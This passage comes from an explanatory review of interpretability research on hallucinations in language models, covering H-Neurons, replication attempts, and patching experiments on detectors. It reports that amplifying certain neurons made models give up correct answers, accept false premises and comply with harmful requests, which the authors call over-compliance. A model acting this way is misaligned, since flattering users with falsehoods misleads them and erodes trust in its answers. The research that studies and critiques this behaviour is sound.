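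In six models, H-Neurons made up at most 0.035% of all neurons. On new trivia answers, half of them wrong, classifiers using only H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

For the causal test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. The team concludes that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even if that means saying something false.

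These tests used constructed questions and measured compliance, so they don't show that suppressing H-Neurons would correct a false sentence in an essay. One test also counts following a misleading document as a failure, although the same behaviour would be faithful if the model had been asked to summarise that document. Gao and colleagues say that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucinations.

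Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two 4-billion-parameter models and confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors. These neurons had only a small causal effect. Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off seven H-Neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%.

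Cavus and colleagues treat these statistically significant changes as support for a causal role, but accuracy fell, which is the wrong direction for neurons that supposedly cause false answers. Over-compliance could explain the fall if the models refused more often, because the scoring counts refusals as wrong. Slight general damage to the models could also explain it, but the team didn't test the models' other abilities.

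The search also doesn't single out a unique set of neurons. In Gemma 3, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had left out, and none of the 22 was selected for all three sets. Retraining the classifier on resamples of the same data often produced a different selection. If many neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty picks a few of them more or less arbitrarily, so a neuron's selection is weak evidence that it matters.

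### Few causal studies of long text

Causal studies of hallucinations in long-form writing are still scarce in 2026. None of the experiments described here changes the hidden states just before a naturally occurring false name or date in a long answer and checks whether the model then writes the correct one.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used signals from a model's internal features as a reward in training, then tested the model on long answers to prompts from LongFact and LongFact++. The trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers averaged 63.4 checkable details, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the drop. The result suggests that internal signals can help reduce errors in long text. But training changes many weights at once, so the result can't show which internal state caused a particular false statement.

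Patching can also show what a detector responds to. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) copied one hidden state from a run with unsupported text into a run with supported text. The detector's output changed by less than 5 percentage points when the state came from layers 0 to 20, but flipped sharply for later layers, with the largest effect at layer 32. The visible text stayed the same, so the detector must have been responding to the hidden state. The experiment doesn't show that this state caused the model to write the unsupported text.
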